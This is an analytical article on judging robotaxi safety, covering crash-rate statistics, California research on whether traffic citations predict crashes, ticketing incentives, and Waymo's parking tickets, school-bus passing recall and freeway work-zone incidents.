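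Crash data arrive late. The IIHS study came out in July 2026 but stopped at December 2024, before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. The hub is more current, but it pools every software release, which can hide a faulty one. Suppose a fleet has had 150 injury crashes in 250 million miles, or 0.6 per million. A faulty release then triples the rate, so the fleet has 36 crashes in the next 20 million miles. The pooled rate rises only to 0.69, which is still 82% below the hub's human benchmark.

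Each release covers too few miles to be judged separately by its crashes. At 4 million miles a week, a release that lasts six weeks covers 24 million. If it has no serious-injury crash, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its crash rate at 3/24, or 0.125 per million miles, which is more than ten times Waymo's current rate. The next release could arrive before anyone could rule out a tenfold increase.

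Waymo decides whether a release is safe to deploy before it has crash data from that release, using simulation, other tests and a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then uses the crash data to check that process. Outsiders can reproduce the crash statistics from public data, but they can't use them to check whether the newest release is safe.

A better record than human drivers is also a modest standard. In an article about the IIHS study, Streetsblog NYC (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues similarly point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted or aggressive drivers, so beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

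### When a car passes a school bus and hits no one

This disagreement was part of the dispute over California's freeway ban. The DMV considered Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard, while Waymo replied that the latest ones "did not involve any injuries or collisions". Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that in earlier disputes the company had pointed to its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so it can't show whether the cars are safe around freeway construction crews.

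The disagreement is sharper when a robotaxi passes a school bus while children are getting off, as Waymo's cars did in Texas. If it hits no one, the crash record doesn't change. Someone who counts only harm could argue that the company's engineers have limited time and might prevent more injuries by working on rear-end collisions.

But a few passes without a crash are weak evidence of safety. If a fleet passes 20 loading buses and hits nobody, the risk per pass could still be as high as 3/20, or about 15%, by the rule of three. No regulator would wait for enough passes to estimate the risk more precisely. The fleet's overall crash rate doesn't show this risk either, because passing loading buses accounts for a tiny share of its miles.

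To find out what the car would have done if a child had stepped out, engineers could add a simulated child to the recorded scene and see whether the software brakes in time. If it doesn't, both sides should want the cars off those routes until the company fixes the fault. If it does brake in time, people who judge by harm may see a minor offence, while others will still want the car to stop, because the rule protects children without anyone having to trust the driver's reactions.

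## Do penalties fall on the most dangerous driving?

Traffic law forbids some driving that harms nobody and permits some that could kill. Law and danger can combine in four ways, and a company that simply tries to avoid penalties makes people safer in only one of them:

| Driving | Example | If the company stops doing it to avoid penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful and dangerous | Passing a school bus while children are getting off | People are safer |
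| Unlawful but harmless | Overstaying at a parking meter on an empty street | Nobody is safer |
| Lawful but dangerous | Turning into a smoke-filled street that nobody has closed | Does not arise, because there is no penalty |
| Unlawful but safer than the lawful alternative | Dropping off a passenger in a restricted zone because the only legal stop is on a busy road | People are less safe |

Waymo said that most of its parking violations in San Francisco followed a drop-off, according to The Washington Times. Part of its explanation is that a car typically pulls into a restricted zone when the only other choice is a busy road or a place far from the customer's destination. Avoiding the busy road may well be safer, but a long walk is usually just an inconvenience, and you can't tell from the ticket which of the two the car was avoiding.

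In a case similar to the smoke-filled street, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 105 vehicles after one drove into smoke at the scene of a fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. If nobody had closed the street, the car may not have broken any rule, in which case police would have had nothing to cite. A manufacturer can recall cars for a dangerous defect even if they have obeyed every traffic law.

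### How well tickets predict crashes among human drivers

Researchers can check whether the human drivers who get tickets are the ones who later crash. Much of the American evidence comes from the California DMV, which has followed a 1% random sample of the state's drivers since the 1960s. Gebers (2003), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, counted the citations that about 185,000 of these drivers received in 1993–95 and the crashes they had in the next three years.

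| Citations, 1993–95 | Drivers | Crashes per 100 drivers, 1996–98 | Drivers with no crash, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124,136 | 12.6 | 89% |
| 1 | 37,526 | 17.8 | 84% |
| 2 | 13,446 | 22.3 | 81% |
| 3 | 5,283 | 24.8 | 79% |
| 4 | 2,293 | 27.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 1,057 | 30.4 | 74% |
| 6 or more | 1,095 | 30.7 | 75% |

Drivers with six or more citations had, on average, 2.4 times as many crashes as drivers with none, yet three-quarters of these frequently cited drivers did not crash. Multiplying out the rows shows that drivers with clean records had about 56% of the crashes, because there were so many of them. Drivers with six or more citations had about 1%, so taking them all off the road would have prevented few crashes.

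Citations were more closely related to crashes that were the driver's fault than to crashes overall. Drivers with four or more citations had 2.3 times as many crashes as drivers with none, and 3.6 times as many crashes for which they were responsible.

Gebers and Peck (2000), in *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers*, tried to predict which drivers would crash. They built an equation from drivers' past citations and crashes, age, sex, licence type, medical conditions and neighbourhood, then tested it on 76,737 other drivers. The equation flagged 10,219 of them as likely to crash within three years. Of those, 2,331 did crash and 7,888, or 77%, did not. Another 7,897 drivers crashed without being flagged.

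The drivers the equation flagged were about twice as likely to crash as the rest (23% against 12%), but it classified only 79% of drivers correctly. Since 87% of drivers had no crash, predicting that nobody would crash would have been more accurate.

A large part of the problem is luck. The average driver in the sample had a reported crash about once every 20 years, and many dangerous mistakes end without one because nobody happens to be in the way. People who drive more also have more chances both to get a ticket and to crash. Gebers attributes men's worse records largely to their extra miles, but neither the table nor Gebers and Peck's equation adjusts for how far each person drove.

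Gebers still defends using driving records, by analogy with life insurance. An insurer can reasonably charge smokers more even though many will live to old age, because it only needs to be right about smokers as a group. Suspending one person's licence is harder to justify. The data also predate smartphones, so the exact ratios may have changed.

Past crashes were also informative, and counting all of them worked better than counting only those the driver was responsible for. This may again reflect how much people drive. It could also mean that some people drive lawfully but leave no room for other people's mistakes, a danger that would never appear in their citation records.

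### California's penalty points compared with crash risk

California gives a driver one point for an ordinary moving violation and two for a major offence, such as drunk driving, reckless driving or hit-and-run. A driver with four points in a year can lose their licence. Gebers (1999), in *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk*, writes that in many places the number of points for each offence is "basically a qualitative assessment without any empirical foundation". The study followed about 140,000 California drivers, so we can compare the points for each offence with drivers' later accidents. Drivers who received several kinds of citation are counted under each kind.

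| Citation, 1984–87 | Points | Crashes per driver, 1988–91 | Compared with drivers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 1 | 0.40 | 2.6 times |
| Hit-and-run | 2 | 0.38 | 2.5 times |
| Unsafe passing | 1 | 0.35 | 2.3 times |
| Failing to give way | 1 | 0.34 | 2.2 times |
| Disobeying a sign or signal | 1 | 0.33 | 2.2 times |
| Turning violation | 1 | 0.31 | 2.1 times |
| Speeding | 1 | 0.29 | 2.0 times |
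| Reckless driving | 2 | 0.26 | 1.7 times |
| Driving under the influence | 2 | 0.25 | 1.7 times |
| No citation | 0 | 0.15 | – |

The points for an offence don't match how likely drivers cited for it are to crash later. Tailgaters, who get one point, rank first for later crashes, while drunk and reckless drivers, who get two, are at the bottom. Hit-and-run, also a two-point offence, is near the top, but only 240 drivers had a citation for it. Gebers also found that among drivers of the same age group, sex and licence type with the same number of past crashes, each one-point citation raised the odds of a later crash by 17%, and each two-point citation by only 10%.

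We shouldn't conclude from these crash counts that tailgating is more dangerous than driving drunk. Courts jail some drunk drivers and the DMV suspends their licences. Gebers suggests these penalties may make them safer afterwards, and people without a licence probably drive less. The counts also give a fatal crash the same weight as one that dents a bumper. By standard estimates, speeding causes at least a third of fatal crashes in the United States, so it would rank much higher if we weighted crashes by severity.

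The table therefore ranks the people who got each citation, not the acts themselves. The clearest example is drivers cited for unsafe equipment, who had 0.37 crashes each, more than speeders did, although a broken light seldom causes a crash. People who get this citation may be more likely to neglect their cars or drive a great deal.

Two Canadian studies that Gebers reviews also cast doubt on the points. In British Columbia, researchers examined nearly two million records and found that right-of-way offences, such as failing to yield and disobeying a signal, were more strongly associated with later at-fault crashes than any other violations. Researchers in Ontario concluded that there are better ways to identify risky drivers than points based on how serious an offence seems. Even so, Gebers found that giving 17 types of offence their own weights predicted human drivers' crashes only slightly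 better than counting their citations.

### Why the correlation may disappear in a fleet

The California studies compare different people. We can't assume that the same relationship holds among cars that all run the same software.

Suppose that half of all drivers are bold and half are cautious. Over three years, a bold driver has a 50% chance of getting a ticket and, independently, a 20% chance of crashing. For a cautious driver, both chances are 10%. Most ticketed drivers are bold, so about 18% of ticketed drivers crash, compared with 14% of drivers without a ticket. In this example, a ticket helps predict crashes only because it is evidence that the driver is bold.

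If every driver is equally bold, drivers with and without tickets have the same chance of crashing (say, 20%), so a ticket predicts nothing. Cars in a fleet running the same software release are much like these drivers. If one Waymo has six parking tickets and another has none, the first has probably spent more time in places where tickets are more likely, such as near Pier 39.

A human driver may speed, tailgate and park badly for the same reason, such as impatience. An automated car might stop in a tow-away zone because of a fault in its map, while a separate part of the system decides when to brake for a pedestrian. Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* makes a similar point, that a robotaxi can avoid collisions and still stop at the wrong kerb. Waymo's fleet does seem to have few injury crashes per mile and thousands of parking tickets.

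Citations could still predict crashes across companies or software releases. For example, a release that runs more red lights might also have more collisions at junctions. But so few companies run robotaxis that a correlation across companies would mean little, and comparing releases would require knowing which software version was running for every citation and every mile driven.

Licensing authorities look at human drivers' tickets partly because individuals crash too rarely for their crash records to be a good measure of how safely they drive. That reason is weaker for a large fleet, which has enough minor crashes to measure directly. A fleet's citations are most useful for dangers too rare to show up in its crash data, such as passing a loading school bus. For those dangers, the details of the offence matter more than the number of citations.

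### Officers, budgets and cameras

An enforcement record also depends on what officers can easily prove. In the 1999 California study, about 24 times as many drivers had been cited for speeding as for following too closely. Yet in the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, following too closely was more common than speeding. Californians may drive differently, but officers can also measure speed with a radar gun, while they have to judge the gap between cars by eye.

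Even the speed recorded on a citation may be wrong. In Florida, nearly a third of speeding citations are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit, and officers there can reduce a driver's fine by writing down a lower speed than they saw.

Local budgets also affect ticketing. Makowsky and Stratmann (2009), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, studied traffic stops in Massachusetts. They expected officers to ticket out-of-town drivers more often because those drivers can't vote in local elections, especially when the town was short of money and couldn't raise property taxes. Across 350 municipalities, fines were both more likely and larger where property tax revenue was lower, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. The same driving could therefore cost a motorist more in a poor town than in a rich one.

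Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, found that tickets increased when local revenue fell but did not drop significantly when it recovered. Someone looking only at the ticket count might think driving got worse in the recession and stayed worse.

Some police departments also set targets for arrests or tickets. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites a 2017 Pew survey in which 37% of officers said their department had a formal or informal quota. The foundation adds that quota bans in four states did little to reduce citations.

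Under Makowsky and Stratmann's theory, a robotaxi company should be an attractive target for fines because it has no vote, but a less attractive one because it can afford lawyers to contest them. California's notices bring in no money. If revenue drives much ticketing, cities will give robotaxis plenty of parking tickets, but officers will have little financial reason to write notices, even though notices are more likely to concern dangerous driving.

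Parking tickets are also easier to issue than citations for moving violations, which skews the record in the same direction. In Austin, an officer can leave a parking ticket under a driverless car's wiper. For a moving violation, police must submit a sworn affidavit to the municipal court, which then has to work out which company representative to summon. By June 2026, Austin police had issued only six such citations to automated vehicles, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). A police lieutenant told the city council that the process was "more time-consuming and cumbersome" than ticketing a human driver.

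Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and citations for illegal passing began soon afterwards, as School Transportation News reported. Without cameras, a district would have to rely on bus drivers and bystanders to report each car. Austin therefore has a record of Waymo's school bus violations partly because its buses have cameras, and a city with no such record may have the same violations.

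Enforcement is sometimes a useful guide to danger. Police are likely to be stricter in places where crashes are common, as Makowsky and Stratmann note in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2008), so a junction with many citations may be a dangerous one. But a company whose cars use that junction often will collect more citations than a rival whose cars avoid it, even if both drive equally well.

Drivers adjust to the police, too. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) found that African-American motorists stopped by police in Massachusetts and Tennessee tended to be driving more slowly in daylight than after dark, while white motorists did not. They argue that African-American drivers take more care when officers can more easily see their race. The recorded speeds therefore partly reflect how much scrutiny drivers expected.

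### What Austin tickets Waymo for

The Wall Street Journal obtained Austin's records of Waymo's parking tickets from 2024 to July 2026. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* gives the total as 83 tickets and $9,325 in fines, or about $112 each, and breaks them down as follows:

- 64 for parking in a tow-away zone
- 13 for not paying at a meter
- 9 for double parking
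- 1 for parking in a space reserved for disabled drivers

These add up to 87. In *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*, Dnistran counts 63 tow-away tickets and says Waymo had paid the 83 citations, for $7,433, and still owed another $1,892. If that is right, the unpaid tickets could account for the extra four. A single ticket might also list two violations. On any of these counts, about three-quarters were for tow-away zones.

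There is a larger discrepancy with Axios, which used information from the city and counted only 20 parking citations for Waymo between November 2024 and the end of May 2026. Unless Waymo received about 60 tickets in the following six weeks, the two counts must come from different records or different ways of searching them. Anyone using Austin's tickets to evaluate Waymo would first have to find out which count is right.

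The fines ranged from $20 to $519 and didn't correspond to the risk of a crash. The largest was for parking in a disabled space, where a stationary car is unlikely to injure anyone but may leave a disabled person with nowhere to park. According to the City of Austin's *Handle a civil parking citation*, this offence is criminal, while ordinary parking violations are civil.

A high fine for that is reasonable, because the city's parking rules are meant to protect "safety and access", according to the City of Austin's *Parking Regulations and Tickets*. Among newer offences, blocking a bike lane can force cyclists into traffic, while misusing an electric charging point mostly annoys other drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *$283 DPS parking ticket in downtown Austin raises questions* reported that fines can also differ greatly between state-run and city-run meters in downtown Austin.

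The tow-away tickets are the hardest to interpret because a tow-away zone might keep a lane clear for fire engines or reserve a kerb for deliveries, and the category covers both. The Next Web treats the 64 tickets as a sign that the software keeps misjudging where it may stop. That is a good reason to look for a fault, but how dangerous each stop was depends on where the car stopped.

Some of the worst stops add little to a tally of parking offences. In January 2025, police had a Waymo towed from an active railway crossing that it was partly blocking. This would add no more to the tally than an expired meter.

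A Waymo also blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The car was going to pick up a passenger near the scene. A police officer drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Drivers have to make way for an ambulance, so the stop was probably unlawful, but none of the parking categories describes it. The same stop on a quiet morning might have inconvenienced nobody.

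Other stops never enter the penalty record because the car has left by the time an officer looks for it. In early 2026, a resident complained about an illegally parked Waymo. According to Austin 311's *Parking Violation Enforcement*, the officer couldn't find the Waymo and ticketed a white Kia instead. Another complaint to Austin 311 said a Waymo was stopped in a traffic lane on Cesar Chavez Street and causing "a huge traffic jam", which the resident said often happened at rush hour. Complaints like these may be mistaken, but they can describe consequences that a ticket leaves out.

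Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco seem to represent little delay on average. The city's transit workers lost just over two hours of service time in 2024 to illegal parking by Waymo's cars and the cars' collisions with transit vehicles, The Washington Times reported. That is about 12 seconds for each of the year's 589 tickets, though a few bad stops may account for most of the lost time.

### Which citations are evidence of danger

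A citation is good evidence of danger if the offence usually puts people at risk, but not if the rule mainly protects something other than safety. For many offences, the danger depends on details that the citation may not include.

| Offence | Evidence of danger? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a loading school bus, blocking a railway crossing, running a red light, failing to give way, following too closely | Good | The car is in someone's path or has left itself too little time to stop |
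| Speeding, illegal turns, crossing a solid line, double parking, stopping in a tow-away zone | Depends on the details | The risk varies with speed, traffic and location |
| Unpaid meters, disabled spaces, misuse of charging points | Poor | The rule mainly protects revenue or access |

Studies of human drivers support some of the first row. Drivers with citations for tailgating, failing to give way or disobeying signals had more than twice as many later crashes as drivers with none. There is no comparable study of robotaxi fleets, so for them the classification is based mostly on how each offence could cause a crash. Even a red-light citation can overstate the danger if the car only stopped half a metre past the line.

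The illegal U-turn in San Bruno belongs in the middle row. The turn may have endangered nobody if the road was empty, but if an oncoming car had to brake, it was a near miss, and the company should treat it as urgently as a minor crash. California's notice doesn't require the officer to record which of these happened.

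## Do penalties change how a fleet drives?

Human drivers often drive differently after a citation for dangerous driving, and economists have measured the change. For robotaxis there are only a few cases, and it's hard to tell how the same fleet would have driven without the penalty.

### What a ticket changes for human drivers

Ticketed drivers tend to be people who drive fast anyway, so comparing them with everyone else is poor evidence of whether the ticket worked. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022) avoids this problem by using data from speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. The cameras recorded more than a million cars over several years, but the town sent a ticket only if a car exceeded the limit by more than a set margin. Drivers just above that margin are much like drivers just below it, except that they get a ticket. If the two groups drive differently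 afterward, the ticket is the likely reason.

After getting a ticket, drivers sped about a third less often and committed another ticketable offence about 70% less often. The change was immediate and had not faded two years later.

The fine also jumped at a higher speed, so Dušek and Traxler could compare drivers on either side of that point too. The estimated additional effect of the larger fine was small and too imprecise to rule out zero. Their explanation is that drivers learn from a ticket that the cameras are in use and roughly revise their expectations, without working out the exact fine for the next offence.

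This makes the result hard to apply to robotaxis. Waymo received about 20 parking tickets a day in San Francisco in the first half of 2026. The company learns nothing new from one more ticket about whether the city enforces its parking rules, so it wouldn't feel the surprise that seems to have changed how the Czech drivers behaved. The size of the fine might matter more to a company that budgets for tickets than it did to those drivers, but the Czech study can't show that.

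Ticketing can also affect people whom the police never stop. This effect is hard to measure because police often write more tickets where crashes are common, so a simple comparison can make it look as if tickets cause crashes. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann studied Massachusetts towns that wrote more tickets because they were short of money. A budget shortfall doesn't make roads more dangerous, so the extra ticketing was a bit like an experiment. It led to fewer crashes and injuries.

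Enforcement moved in the other direction in Oregon in February 2003, when budget cuts led the state to lay off 35% of the troopers who patrolled its roads. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) found that citations dropped sharply and that road injuries and deaths rose significantly. The increase was largest in good weather and outside cities, where state troopers matter most. DeAngelo and Hansen estimated that about $309,000 of extra spending on state police would prevent one highway death.

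Oregon's drivers probably sped up because they saw or expected fewer patrol cars. A robotaxi drives the same way whether or not an officer is watching, unless programmed otherwise. Police observations are therefore more representative of robotaxis' driving than of people's, since people slow down near a patrol car. But more patrols can change a fleet's driving only if the company receives more citations and someone there acts on them.

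### New York's discount for delivery firms

Delivery companies faced fleet fines long before robotaxi companies did. A van that makes 100 deliveries a day in Manhattan will often have nowhere legal to stop, and its owner may receive thousands of tickets a year. New York City's Stipulated Fine Program lets such companies pay a reduced, fixed amount for each type of parking ticket if they give up the right to contest the tickets.

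The discount may be no more than a company could save by contesting its tickets. In an illustrative case, a company that contested all its $115 tickets and got a quarter dismissed would pay about $86 a ticket on average, plus the cost of contesting them. A programme that charged it $86 a ticket and held no hearings would leave the city's income from fines unchanged and save both sides work. If the discount exceeds what the company could have saved by contesting, each illegal stop becomes cheaper, and the company has less reason to avoid the next one.

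The programme treats a parking ticket as a price for using the kerb, in Cooter's sense, and hardly as a punishment. This may be right for a van that unloads for five minutes too long in a commercial bay, but it is harder to defend for one that blocks a bike lane. Giving up hearings also makes the record harder to learn from, because nobody finds out which tickets were mistakes.

A city could get more out of such an arrangement by tying the discount to performance. For example, it could charge a robotaxi company 80% of the standard fine if its tickets per 1,000 drop-offs had fallen by a fifth since the previous year, and the full fine otherwise. To qualify, the company would have to report its number of drop-offs, which the city would need anyway to judge whether the cars were parking better.

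New York is a precedent for billing a fleet, but it isn't evidence that the bills make a fleet park better, because companies choose whether to join the program, and those that do may differ from the rest in how often they park illegally.

### Parking tickets in San Francisco

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco increased partly because its fleet grew. The company had roughly 300 cars in the city in 2024. Gazetteer SF reports that it had more than 800 across the whole Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 in July 2026.

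| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking tickets | 589 | 4,178 | 4,131 |
| Tickets at an annual rate | 589 | 4,178 | About 7,500 |
| Cars | About 300 | Over 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Tickets per car per year | About 2 | About 5 | About 6 |

Tickets per year rose almost thirteenfold while the fleet grew about fourfold, so tickets per car roughly tripled. Most of that increase came between 2024 and 2025.

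The estimate is rough. Many of the Bay Area cars spend time outside San Francisco, where the city can't ticket them, so the rate for cars working in the city may be higher than six. Waymo was also adding cars throughout 2025 and 2026, so dividing a year's tickets by the fleet's size in one month could make the rate look too high or too low.

More important, a car that carries more passengers makes more stops. If the average car made three times as many drop-offs in 2026 as in 2024, that could explain the whole increase in tickets per car, without any change in how well the cars parked. Parking officers may also be patrolling more, or may have learned to look out for Waymos at kerbs where the cars often stop illegally.

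Even with these doubts, the figures suggest that parking fines were not quickly improving how the fleet parked. Six tickets a year cost about $700 per car, which is probably too little to meet Becker's condition for deterrence. But the case doesn't show what a $1,000 fine would do, because the city never charged one for an ordinary illegal stop.

The addresses on the tickets are more informative than the total. According to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), officers wrote 577 of the tickets at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. Electrek attributes the data to city records obtained by Gazetteer SF. Maxwell's November article gives the same figure for North Point Street, but the figure may come from the same records, so it isn't independent confirmation. The figure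 is plausible, and anyone with access to the city's ticket data could check it in a few minutes.

If this is right, Waymo's cars got an average of one ticket a day at one address for more than 18 months. The three locations together account for about 15% of Waymo's tickets. Programming the cars not to stop at a particular kerb should be far easier than training them to judge every kerb in the city, so it looks as if nobody at Waymo used the tickets to make even this simple change.

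The dates of the tickets could change that conclusion. Suppose that 500 of the 577 tickets came in the first half of 2025 and almost none after that. Waymo would have noticed the problem and fixed it, perhaps more slowly than it should have. If the tickets instead kept arriving at the same rate until July 2026, Waymo either didn't look or decided that the kerb was worth about $66,000 in fines. Both patterns produce the same total, so a monthly count for each address would be a better test of learning than any citywide figure.

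To find out whether fines change how Waymo's cars drive, San Francisco could take the 20 kerbs where Waymo gets the most tickets, choose ten at random, and triple the patrols there for six months. It would have to count illegal stops with cameras, because extra patrols would produce extra tickets even if the cars behaved as before. If illegal stops fell at the ten kerbs with extra patrols and not at the others, the fines would be the likely reason.

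### School buses in Austin

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. This explanation comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

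The release gave every car in the fleet the same fault.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case of the fault |
| 25 September | Waymo receives the first of 12 citations that it later links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause, and NHTSA opens an investigation |
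| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars, and receives the last of the 12 citations on 14 November |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes another school bus, after a remote assistance worker gives it a wrong answer about the bus |
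| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

It is unclear how much the citations helped. Waymo found the violation of 22 September through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. Its engineers then investigated because cars were passing school buses more often than before. The citations may have added urgency, and so may the federal investigation, which began after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going round a stopped school bus. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how much each of these mattered.

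Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, two weeks before its safety board decided on a recall and more than three weeks before it filed it, so the recall, at least, did not cause the repair. A year later, Waymo again updated its cars before filing a recall, this time for a fault in how they responded to officers directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo completed that update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November.

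A software recall of this kind is useful mainly as a public commitment. Waymo had to describe the fault, say what it had changed, and give the date by which every car had the new software. NHTSA could then check whether the violations stopped after that date.

Waymo's school bus incidents continued after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that the agency says "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation came after the fix. The agency closed that investigation in favour of the new one, which will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA has not reached a finding. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's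 *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix, even though a majority of them happened then. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. NHTSA has not made the total public, so the counts in this example are invented. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 25 school weeks that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the number per week would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.2. If the fleet also grew, the improvement per car would be larger.

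However, Waymo told the regulator that all the affected cars had received the remedy, not that it had halved the problem, and its cars were still driving past buses while children got off. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did. This matters for the engineers because a repair can completely fix one fault and leave another untouched.

Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is better evidence of improvement than a count of incidents before and after the fix. Waymo received the 12 citations in the recall report over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 30 more in the nearly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Receiving none is very unlikely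 to be luck if the cars met as many buses as before and the buses' cameras were still catching violations.

Waymo may have routed its cars away from schools at the end of the day, which would reduce citations without making the software any better at recognising a stop arm. Children would still be safer, but the problem could come back when the routes changed. To distinguish rerouting from better software, we would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met each month.

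The counts also cover different things. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, while the recall report includes only the citations that Waymo linked to one fault. Comparing the 12 with the 19 would therefore not show whether the fleet's driving improved.

Waymo has the data for a cleaner test of the repair because it installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so cars with the old and new software were meeting school buses on the same days. If, for example, the old version passed 1 in 200 stopped buses and the new one passed 1 in 5,000, the update would probably explain the difference. That comparison would show whether the repair worked, but not whether Waymo would have made it as quickly without the citations. Testing that would require a similar fault in a city that doesn't put cameras on its buses.

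### Do 98% of drivers learn from one citation?

Police at Austin's school district said that 98% of drivers cited for passing a school bus never got a second citation for it. They took this as a sign that people learn from citations, and contrasted it with Waymo's cars, which kept breaking the same law.

The 98% doesn't show that anybody learned. Take a driver who has already had one citation, meets 20 stopped school buses over the next year and wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 of them, exactly as before. Even if the cameras catch every violation, the chance that this driver gets no second citation is

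(1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

So 98% of such drivers would avoid a second citation even if the first had no effect. If the first citation had halved their violations, the figure would be 99%, and the difference would be hard to notice.

A fleet that also passes 1 in 1,000 stopped buses but meets 20,000 of them would collect about 20 citations. It drives as well as the human driver but looks far worse, because all its violations go on one company's record. A thousand human drivers who each met 20 buses would also collect about 20 citations between them, but police would see them as different people who each made one mistake.

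Counting citations by car instead would make the fleet appear to learn quickly. If 200 robotaxis each met 100 of those buses, about 90% of them would finish the year without a citation, and more than 90% of the cited cars would not get a second. This would not show that the cited cars had learned from their citations, since all 200 run the same software.

The police could still be right that people learn from citations. The Czech drivers did, and a citation for endangering children may leave a stronger impression than one for speeding. To test this, the district could look for drivers who passed a bus but weren't cited, for example because the plate in the camera's picture was too blurred for court but clear enough for a researcher to read. If 4% of those drivers were caught again, compared with 2% of the cited drivers, the citation probably made a difference.

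The useful figure for Waymo is how many stopped buses its cars pass for every 1,000 they meet, before and after each software change. Even without the 98% figure, the police had good reason to complain that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses after the company claimed to have fixed the fault.

### Work zones on the freeway

The penalties in the third case went much further because a driving error in a freeway work zone can kill someone. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and problems with road closures appeared the following spring.

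On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars became aware of planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes these incidents and attributes them to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

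In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a construction zone that month. He said there were signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones a higher priority than other hazards, and slow the cars down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

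Andrew Hawkins of the Verge pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that remote help has limits at freeway speeds. A car doing 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second. If a person takes five seconds to look at the camera images and reply, the car travels more than 150 metres before the advice arrives, unless it slows down by itself.

The recall report says freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dates the return to late July. Waymo may have started with empty cars or on only a few roads, which would explain the different dates, though neither account says so.

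The incursions soon resumed as well. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. (The three on 9 November may be the Burlingame cars under a different date. An article on 17 November, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), puts the Burlingame closure in the previous week, which fits the later date better.)

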